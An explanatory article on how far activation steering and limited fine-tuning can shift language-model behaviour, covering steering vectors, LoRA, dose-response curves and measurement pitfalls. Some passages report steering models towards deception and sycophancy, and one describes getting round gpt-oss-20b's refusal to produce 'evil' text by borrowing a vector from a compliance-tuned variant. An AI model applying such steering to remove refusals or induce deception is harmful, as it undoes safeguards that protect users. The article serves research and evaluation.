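# Ceiling effects of partial steering and fine-tuning on the behaviour of language models

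## What are partial interventions, and what does it mean for them to hit a ceiling?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers set its behaviour mainly through training, which adjusts billions of stored numbers called parameters or weights. Other methods need less computation and can change the behaviour of a model that has already been trained. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the parameters. Limited fine-tuning resumes training, but uses few examples or adjusts only a small share of the parameters. Researchers have used such methods to make models more truthful, less likely to flatter the user, or more or less likely to refuse a request.

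These interventions are partial because each alters a small part of what the model computes. It takes experiments to find out how far such a small change can move a model towards a chosen behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the findings may not hold for much larger systems.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

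Before a model can process a text, it cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two blocks that make up a layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector that is already there:

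new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The model's vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Modern models rescale a copy of the activation to a standard size before each block works on it, a step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

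### Steering

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a term to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, the "dose". A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. At α = 0 the model is back to normal. The method relies on the idea that a concept such as politeness or refusal corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations.

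The commonest way to find that direction is the difference of means. Suppose the goal is a model that writes favourable restaurant reviews.

1. Collect pairs of examples. Both members of a pair share a prompt (a request for a review), but one response praises the restaurant and the other complains about it.
2. Run each prompt and response through the model and record the activation at one chosen layer.
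3. Average the activations for the praising responses to get μ₊, and those for the complaining responses to get μ₋.
4. Subtract one average from the other: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. While the model writes new text, add αv to the residual stream at that layer.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. In a simplified example, activations have only two entries, the first tracking praise and the second tracking the topic of restaurants. If μ₊ is (3, 5) and μ₋ is (1, 5), then v is (2, 0), because the topic cancels out. A new activation of (0, 4) becomes (2, 4) at α = 1 and (6, 4) at α = 3, which is twice as far along the praise axis as the average praising example. Real activations have far more entries, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

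Published steering methods differ at almost every step. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two of them. Activation Addition, an early version, takes the difference between a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. When matched counterexamples don't exist, a common shortcut is to subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

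The units of α vary too. In the plain recipe, α = 1 means adding v once, which moves the average complaint exactly onto the average praise. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead rescales the vector to length one, then multiplies it by a fraction of the length of each token's activation. The same α can therefore be a mild intervention in one paper and an overwhelming one in another.

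The projection of an activation h onto v is the distance that h extends along v's direction (h·v divided by the length of v). Steering raises the projection of every activation by the same amount, whatever it was before. A related method, "setting", forces the projection to a chosen value, and another, activation capping, limits it only when it passes a threshold.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small, separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each entry in the list, called an SAE latent, has its own direction, and the activation is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Many latents track something a person can name, such as a language or a topic, so an experimenter can steer by raising or setting a single one. However, Venhoff,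 Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that an SAE finds directions that account for variation in the activations, which need not be the directions that cause the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on new material and lets every parameter change. For each example, the training program measures the error between the model's output and the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for good outputs instead of a desired output. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting the path that a single run takes across it. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect on how the model processes every later input, and it can damage abilities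 that the new material does not exercise.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes much less. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix W. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W ← W + (s/r)·BA

Here r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the addition can move the layer's output, and s is a scaling constant. (The LoRA literature also writes this constant as α, which is unrelated to steering strength.) For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in the number of trained parameters.

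*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering, LoRA and the retraining of one layer with a single formula. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. Each intervention changes W, b or both. The table is based on the paper's comparison, and its last column gives the size of each change for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, using a LoRA rank of 8.

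| Intervention | What it adds to the layer's output | Adjustable numbers | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining one layer's weights and bias | ΔW·h + Δb | inputs × outputs + outputs | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA on the same layer | BA·h | rank × (inputs + outputs) | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | αv | outputs | 4,096 |

The middle column matters as much as the counts. LoRA's addition depends on h, so it can be large for restaurant reviews and tiny for a request for computer code, whereas a steering vector adds the same αv to both.

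"Partial" thus has several meanings. Steering usually acts at one layer and along one direction, sometimes only at selected tokens. Changing one SAE latent leaves the others unchanged. LoRA may reach every layer, but its low rank limits the kind of change it can make in each. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction and is partial only when the training itself is partial. For example, training on a hundred examples can change every weight but still show the desired behaviour in only a hundred situations. A small change can have large effects, because every later layer processes the altered activation and every later token builds on the altered text.

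### Gap recovered

To compare such different interventions, researchers often report the share of a distance that each one covers:

gap recovered = (score with the intervention − baseline score) ÷ (target score − baseline score)

If an unmodified model scores 20 on some measure of a behaviour, the target is 90, and steering raises the score to 55, the gap recovered is 35 of 70 points, or 50 per cent. An intervention that does nothing gets 0, one that moves the score away from the target gets a negative value, and one that overshoots the target gets more than 100 per cent. The score is an average over many outputs. If the outputs are reviews, a 55 could mean that every review is lukewarm or that about half of them are glowing.

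*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used this ratio to evaluate a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. The baseline was the weaker model's performance. The target, which the paper called the "strong ceiling", was the performance of the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct labels. In work on steering, the baseline is normally the unmodified model, but the target varies, so a percentage means little without knowing which target was used.

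The same steered model, scoring 55, can be credited with different shares of the full effect depending on the score used for comparison. A well-written prompt that asks for the behaviour might bring the unmodified model to 60. Measured against that score, steering has recovered 35 of 40 points, or 87.5 per cent. Measured against a fully fine-tuned model that scores 90, it has recovered 50 per cent, as before. Measured against the top of a 100-point scale, it has recovered about 44 per cent.

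Published targets differ at least as much. Venhoff and colleagues steer a base model, one trained only to predict text, and their target is a "thinking" model, one trained further to reason at length before it answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tests whether steering vectors transfer between related models, and assigns the value 1 to a model that uses its own vectors. A score of 1 there means that transferred vectors work as well as the model's own, but it does not measure how far steering falls short of full fine-tuning.

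The formula can mislead in two ways. When the baseline and target are close together, noise can look like success. With a baseline of 20 and a target of 24, a chance gain of two points gives a result of 50 per cent. The result also depends on the type of score. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form to measure how much of a steering effect survives later training. It treats its two versions of the ratio as not directly comparable, because one uses a score with effectively no upper limit and the other uses a score that is often near 0 or 1.

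### Four kinds of ceiling

Steering hits a ceiling when raising α further no longer raises the score. The term covers four different situations, which call for different remedies.

An intervention may hit a ceiling because the score has no room left to rise. Steering experiments often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, for instance from 0 to 100. Once the judge gives every restaurant review 100, a stronger steering vector may well make the reviews more gushing, but the score cannot increase. This ceiling comes from the measurement, and a scale with more room removes it.

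Saturation happens when the model's response stops increasing as the intervention gets stronger. For example, a steered model's score can level off at 60 out of 100 even as the steering strength α keeps growing. A better test will not help, because the scale already has room for higher scores. The experimenter has to try another vector, layer or method.

Sometimes steering makes the output incoherent before the model fully shows the target behaviour. Xu and colleagues distinguish "preference", the model's leaning towards the target concept, from "utility", its ability to produce a coherent answer that fits the request. A restaurant review made up of approving adjectives and stray symbols shows a strong preference for positive sentiment but has no utility. The usable ceiling is the most behaviour an experimenter can get while the output stays coherent and on topic, and it can be well below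 the highest score that steering reaches. One proposed explanation is that a large αv can push an activation outside the activation manifold, the region that the model's activations occupy on ordinary inputs, and that later layers no longer process it reliably there.

Finally, the limit may be part of the method, as with the threshold in activation capping. If a capped model shows only a little of some behaviour, that reflects the threshold its designers chose, and changing the threshold moves the ceiling.

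## How does behaviour change as steering gets stronger?

To find where a steered model's behaviour stops increasing, an experimenter runs the same prompts at several steering strengths (α) and scores the outputs at each one. Plotting the score against α gives a dose-response curve. In practice the curve bends, which means that equal increases in α don't have equal effects. Some published curves rise and then fall back, while others rise and stay high.

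### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*.) The behaviours fall into five categories:

- personality traits, such as extraversion
- misalignment behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering the user)
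- persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
- public figures, such as Marie Curie
- style cues, such as writing in capital letters

Each behaviour had five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or something neutral, and every prompt was paired with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15, about halfway up the model. This vector was then added at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 in three separate passes, for the trait, coherence, and relevance to the question.

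As steering gets stronger, the trait score rises at first, peaks at low to moderate strengths and then declines. Coherence and relevance fall steadily and approach zero at the top of the range, so the answers have already deteriorated by the time the trait score peaks. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes earlier work in which both GPT-4 and human evaluators gave lower marks to text written under strong steering.

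The strength at which the trait score peaks depends partly on the steering vector. For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to compute the vector. With few examples, the score peaked at a low strength. With more, it kept rising at higher strengths, and the text also broke down at a higher strength. A small sample contains accidental differences between the two sets of prompts, and a large α amplifies these along with the trait. At least some of the downturn therefore seems to come from noise in the vector, which experimenters can reduce by using more examples.

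The separation between positive and negative examples did not help to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The category of behaviour mattered a great deal. As a comparison, Bas and Novak gave the same model a one-line instruction ("You are ...") and no steering. These are the average trait scores for the four categories where the paper gives figures for both methods:

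| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition, meaning the style of the model's responses, but cannot supply the facts that an identity requires. Llama scores 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it evidently contains enough information about Marie Curie to imitate her, but adding a "Marie Curie" direction at one layer doesn't bring that information out. Another layer might work better, and Bas and Novak list their use of a single layer as a limitation.

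The small advantages at the top of the table look less impressive next to the relevance and coherence scores. Relevance averaged 44.0 across all steering trials, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a stronger OpenAI model that was also prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. The paper reports these averages for all categories combined, so the personality score of 90.8 may include many answers that don't address the question. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above prompting, among the largest gains in the study, but this result is especially hard to interpret because a model that no longer addresses the question is likely to make things up whatever the vector represents.

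The paper's results on peaks are also hard to reconcile with its category averages. In the test of different strengths, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompting, however, personality traits averaged more than 20 points higher than archetypes. Some of this discrepancy may arise because peaks and averages are different quantities. The general shape of the curve is better established than the ranking of the categories.

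### A curve that rises and stays up

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a differently shaped curve. They steered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion, towards 12 concepts that included joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. At each strength they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B to judge, yes or no, whether the concept was present in each continuation. The concept probability is the share of yes answers.

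In most cases the concept probability followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. It barely changed at low steering strengths, rose steeply over a middle range, then levelled off near the top without falling. In their appendix, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the sigmoid prediction as true more often than false. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and cleaner when vectors were added at middle layers than at early ones.

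In a separate measurement over a million tokens of web text, steering in either direction raised the model's cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly it predicts real text. Close to α = 0, the increase grows roughly with the square of the steering strength, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. At large strengths the increase levels off, because the model's predictions by then barely depend on the text it is given and stronger steering can't make them much worse.

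In the same experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tracked the probability of individual next tokens, and many followed an inverted U. As steering got stronger, most tokens related to the concept became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely and displaced the rest. Under very strong steering towards joy, the most probable tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The concept as a whole can therefore stay equally common in the output while the range of words expressing it shrinks to a handful.

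That pattern suggests a way to choose α, which the paper describes in two steps. First, the experimenter finds the strength at which the output visibly degenerates and rules out anything higher. Then, from the remaining values, they choose the α that most strongly expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy acceptable. The highest usable α therefore depends on how large a rise the experimenter will accept.

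### How narrow the useful range can be

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had set an SAE latent to a high value. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried the same with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower, using one latent at layer 15 that tracks mentions of the tower. Louapre scaled the latent's direction to length one, added it to the residual stream at strengths from 0 to about 14, and ran 50 prompts at each strength. A judge rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency.

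Below a strength of 5, steering had no visible effect. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower in its answers, and its instruction following and fluency dropped abruptly. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The transition centred on strengths of 7 to 9, where the added vector is about half as long as a typical activation at that layer. Louapre picked 8.5 as the best value.

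Even a steering strength of 8.5 was a compromise. Louapre used a larger set of 400 prompts to compare the model steered at that strength with an unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model scored 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following the prompt's instruction. It scored 0.78 for fluency, compared with 1.55 for the prompted model. Louapre combined the three ratings of each answer using the harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. The prompted model averaged 1.67 on this measure and the steered model 0.44.

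The average harmonic mean of 0.44 is lower than the separate average scores would suggest. An answer that scored exactly 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 would have a harmonic mean of about 1.0. The average could be as low as 0.44 only if many answers failed completely on at least one measure, for instance by being fluent without mentioning the tower or by mentioning it in gibberish. No single steering strength α suited every prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered well at α = 8 and broke down at 11, but when asked for business ideas, it showed no clear effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11.

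Some changes to the method raised the ceiling. Setting the latent to a fixed value instead of adding to it produced more mentions of the tower without worsening the other scores. Louapre also made the sampling less random and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used. Fluency improved, so the earlier sampling settings had caused part of the damage, which was avoidable without weaker steering. Steering several Eiffel Tower latents together, up to eight across four layers, brought only marginal gains.

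These numbers don't apply to other models. Anthropic reported steering Claude 3 Sonnet with values of 5 to 10 times a latent's highest observed activation. For Louapre's latent, that would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, yet the Llama model almost always produced gibberish above 20. Louapre could not explain the difference, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3 Sonnet. Greater model size alone may not remove the trade-off between steering and coherence. *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a test of Auto Steer, Goodfire's feature-steering method, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten steering goals and 30 prompts for each. Coherence fell by about 0.6 points on the judge's scale, and the target behaviour was still weaker than with a plain prompt.

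### Why some curves fall and others don't

Bas and Novak's trait scores fall back at high steering strengths, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues' concept probabilities mostly do not. The two studies differ in their models, range of strengths and scoring rules.

The choice of model is an unlikely explanation, because the sigmoid appeared across several model families, including models close in size to Llama 3.1 8B. But both of the clear inverted Us, Bas and Novak's and Louapre's, come from Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has published both kinds of score for the same steered outputs, so some peculiarity of that model remains possible.

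Both papers increase α until the model stops producing sensible text, and at that point the sigmoid curve is still high while the other is low, so a difference in range does not explain the difference in shape. The units of α are not comparable between the papers, but each has its own sign of breakdown. Bas and Novak's range extends to where coherence is close to zero, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues' extends to where cross-entropy has gone flat.

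The scoring rules differ in a way that would produce this result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a page that repeats "happiness" gets a yes. Bas and Novak's judge graded how far a response displays the trait, using a separate rubric for each behaviour, and a page of repeated words displays most traits poorly.

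An example with invented numbers shows how one set of outputs can give both shapes. Suppose the chance that a text contains a concept word rises with α, the chance that it is coherent falls, and the two are independent. Multiplying these chances gives the share of texts that are coherent and contain a concept word.

| Strength | Contains a concept word | Is coherent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
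| 1 | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The second column is a sigmoid and the last is an inverted U. A judge with a permissive rule gives scores similar to the second column, while a judge who expects a meaningful answer gives scores closer to the last. Bas and Novak scored coherence separately, so their trait score is not exactly this product, but a rubric for "shows extraversion" is hard to satisfy with broken text.

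Taimeskhanov and colleagues found direct evidence that the judging rule affects the shape of the curve. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge had accepted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction, with examples of what should not count, removed most of this rise.

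The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because Louapre's judge was also told to ignore grammar and coherence, and the Eiffel Tower score still fell. The kind of text a model produces when steering overwhelms it also matters. The vectors for joy and evil produced whole words about joy and evil, which still count as the concept. The Eiffel Tower latent produced the letter E, which is the model's first token for "Eiffel" but which no judge would recognise as the tower. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar failures in some of their exceptions, where a dash or a full stop became the most probable token and the concept probability stopped following an S-shaped curve. On this reading, the concept score stays high after the breakdown only if the model is still producing words about the concept. An experimenter could test this by having both kinds of judge score the same outputs over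 the full range of steering strengths.

Counting decisions also avoids the problem. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played a lottery game as 40 simulated players. Each player chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens (a play currency) and an even chance of winning n tokens or nothing, with n ranging from 10 to 180. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble once n exceeds 100. Without steering, the model switched at about 125, which is slightly cautious.

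Fan and colleagues then raised two SAE latents related to risk. With the latents at 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale that ends at 1, the players began to gamble at around 75 tokens. At 0.7 and 0.5, they began at 65 to 70, so stronger steering had a somewhat larger effect, measured without a judge. Short persona prompts gave much less gradual control. Calling the player "barely risky" changed nothing, while "slightly risky" moved the switching point to 20 or 25. However, two steering strengths are too few to show where the effect would level off, and a choice between two options doesn't show whether the model could still write a coherent paragraph.

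Prompting the model with a risk-taking persona changed its behaviour more than steering did in this game. In a separate comparison, players with the persona switched at about 20 tokens and steered players at a little over 50. Steering moved the switching point by 75 of the 105 tokens needed to match the persona prompt, recovering about 71 per cent of the gap. When Fan and colleagues instead showed the model worked examples of risky choices, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101, so steering had a much larger effect than that method.

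### How much room a trait has to rise

If a behaviour doesn't change as steering gets stronger, it can mean that steering has failed or that the model already shows the behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) separated these cases for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built a difference-of-means vector for each trait and steered at several layers, with strengths from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. A judge scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They averaged the scores over the layers and labelled each trait by its baseline (the score without steering) and its gain (the score at strength 2.5 minus the baseline).

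- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
- A trait is steerable if its baseline is below 70, its gain is at least 10 and the score trends upwards with strength at one layer or more.
- A trait is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the procedure cannot produce a usable vector at all.

The traits come from four areas: clinician manner, general style and personality, primary-school teaching, and completing tasks as an AI agent. The counts below are for steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

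| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | | 18 / 29 / 5 | |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b leave out one general trait, "evil", for which the procedure produced no vector.

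All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, are natural in both models. Steering made the most difference to Qwen3-8B when it pushed the model to be hyperbolic, impolite, rigid about protocol, prone to hallucination or "enmeshed" with a patient. Hyperbole also had the largest gain in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues infer that training has already pushed the models towards helpful, competent behaviour, and that steering mostly brings out behaviour that departs from it.

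The scale's upper limit of 100 contributes to this pattern. A trait with a baseline of 70 can gain at most 30 points, and one with a baseline of 95 at most 5, however well the vector works. A fixed threshold of 10 points is therefore harder to reach from a high baseline. Suppose steering lifts one trait from 20 to 30 and another from 85 to 93. The first counts as steerable and the second as natural, although the first covered only an eighth of the distance to 100 and the second covered more than half. A small gain for a natural trait therefore does not show that the model resists steering, because the scale may have limited the gain.

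Zeng and colleagues' measure of gain can also hide an effect. It compares only the two ends of the range, so a trait that peaks at a strength of 1.5 and returns to its starting level at 2.5 looks the same as one that never moved. Averaging over layers can hide an effect too. With five layers, a gain of 40 points at one and none at the others averages 8, which is below the threshold. When Zeng and colleagues varied the cut-offs, moving the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed up to ten in each model, close to a fifth of the traits. They recommend reading the labels as a rough division. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models tested, so it graded its own answers. On three traits, its scores followed the same trends as those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini when both judged text from a third model.

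"Intractable" can also describe a limit of the procedure rather than of the model. The procedure needs examples of the model displaying the trait, and gpt-oss-20b refused to write any when the instructions contained the word "evil". Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector from the answers of a publicly available variant, fine-tuned to put completing the request ahead of honesty and consent, and added it to the original model. The evil score reached 61.6 at layer 14 and a strength of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 44. So wide a spread on a 100-point scale means that most answers scored near one end or the other, so the vector made some answers thoroughly evil and barely changed others.

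## Could the ceiling come from how the behaviour is measured?

A score sometimes stops rising because of how the experimenter averaged the results, computed the vector, set the questions, chose the strength or graded the text. The same choices can also hide a real limit.

### Averages that mix opposite effects

An average hides a lot when steering changes some answers greatly and others hardly at all, as Zeng and colleagues' "evil" vector did, and even more when steering moves the behaviour in the wrong direction on some inputs. Suppose an unsteered model scores 40 out of 100 on every prompt, and the target is 100. At a steering strength of 1, half the prompts gain 60 points and the other half lose 20. The vector has closed the whole gap on half the prompts and widened it on the rest, but the mean gain is only 20 points, a third of the gap, which looks like a weak effect close to its limit.

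Now let each effect grow in proportion to α until the score reaches an end of the scale:

| Strength | Responsive half | Reversed half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The mean peaks at 60, then falls to 50 and stays there, but no individual prompt follows that curve. An experimenter who saw only the last column might conclude that the model's response saturates around the middle of the scale, and would have no reason to ask what the reversed prompts have in common.

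Real models do respond this unevenly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that fits the target behaviour and one that does not. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the fitting answer (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it computes probabilities). They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive when steering works as intended and negative when it backfires.

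For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions and some were negative. On several datasets, almost half the questions moved the wrong way. Some datasets, including one that tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, split into two clusters much like the invented example. A logit difference has no upper limit, so the top of a scale can't explain these results. But the range of strengths is narrow, and a straight line can't show where a curve bends, so the experiment shows that averages hide reversals but much less about how far steering could eventually push each answer.

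The answer format accounts for part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter or word stood for the target behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". The models were still easier to steer towards one answer than the other, and the favoured answer differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. A typical slope close to zero may mean that the behaviour can't be steered, but Tan and colleagues note that the examples may instead have been too few or too poor, or that the dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately.

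In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 example pairs for each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Depending on which of seven ways the example prompts were written, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on 29 to 43 per cent of the test questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

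One predictor of steerability was how well the example pairs agree. Each pair has its own difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If two differences are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), which is less than a third as long as either because the first entries cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average in Braun's most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where far more had cancelled out. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations lay far apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

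These are correlations from one model and one test format. Bas and Novak scored free text and found no link between how well the examples were separated and how well steering worked, so Braun's second predictor may not extend beyond multiple choice.

### A noisy vector can look like a resistant model

A steering vector is an estimate from a limited sample, and a poor estimate can produce a flat dose-response curve on a model that would respond well to a better one. A simplified calculation shows how much the sample size matters. Suppose the true difference between the two kinds of example has length 1, and each pair adds random noise of length s. Averaging n pairs shrinks the noise to s/√n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost at right angles, so two vectors computed from separate samples should have a cosine similarity of about

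1 / (1 + s²/n)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. With s = 10, the expected cosine is 0.2 for 25 pairs, 0.5 for 100 and 0.9 for 900. At 100 pairs, noise makes up half the vector's squared length. With that much noise, the text may break down before the behaviour appears, which would be a more extreme version of what Bas and Novak saw with few examples.

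Experimenters can detect this with a stability check:

1. Split the example pairs at random into two halves.
2. Compute a steering vector from each half.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. Repeat with new random splits and report the spread.

If the cosines are close to 1 and the curve is still flat, the cause is probably the model, the layer or the behaviour itself. If they are close to 0 or keep changing sign, the flat curve is not evidence about the model.

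The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* reports that a formality vector had almost no effect on Mistral-7B in either direction. The unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a measure the post describes as running from 0 to 5, which left little room for positive steering but plenty for negative steering. Vectors recomputed from random subsets containing 70 per cent of the example pairs had cosines with each other of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the procedure had not found a consistent direction. A sentiment vector for the same model, computed from the same share of its data, had a cosine of 0.95 and steered successfully.

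The comparison is suggestive, though it rests on one vector per model and concept. The formality vector for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also unstable at 70 per cent of the 69 pairs, with a cosine of 0.64, but reached 0.97 at 90 per cent. The post argues that more data would not fix the Mistral vector because its sign kept flipping, but gives no 90 per cent result for it. The 0.97 also overstates how stable the Qwen vector is, because any two subsets of 62 pairs drawn from 69 share at least 55 pairs and are bound to give similar vectors. Comparing vectors from separate halves of the data avoids this overlap.

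A steering vector can be stable and still steer badly. Braun found that for most datasets, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a 500-pair vector, yet steering remained unreliable on many of those datasets. Some of the prompt versions with explicit instructions gave nearly the same vector from as few as 10 pairs, but steered no better than the others. Checking stability can therefore rule out sampling noise as the cause of a flat curve, but it can't show that the vector represents the intended behaviour.

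### Multiple choice and free text can disagree

Much of the evidence on steering comes from multiple-choice tests, which are easy to score because only the probabilities of the answer letters are needed. A vector can raise such a score by favouring a letter regardless of what that letter stands for. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to classify behaviour in a given setting as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). Gao and colleagues computed vectors with this lettering, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

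With the original lettering, steering shifted the model towards the intended label by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When every label had a new letter, the shift towards the intended label was −0.33 in one arrangement and −0.97 in the other, while the shift towards the old letter was still about 3. The vectors were largely steering towards a letter, although on a dataset of moral judgements the meaning had more influence than the letter. Randomising the letters while computing the vector, as Tan and colleagues did, should also reduce the problem.

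Multiple-choice scores can also hide a ceiling, because they don't measure whether the model can still write coherently. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a common scoring rule that counts only the probabilities of the two answers and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose an unsteered model gives the answer that fits the behaviour a probability of 60 per cent and the other answer 30 per cent. The rescaled score is 67 per cent. Very strong steering might reduce the two probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01 per cent, with the other 99.9 per cent going to meaningless tokens. The score would then rise to 90 per cent, although the model would almost certainly write nonsense.

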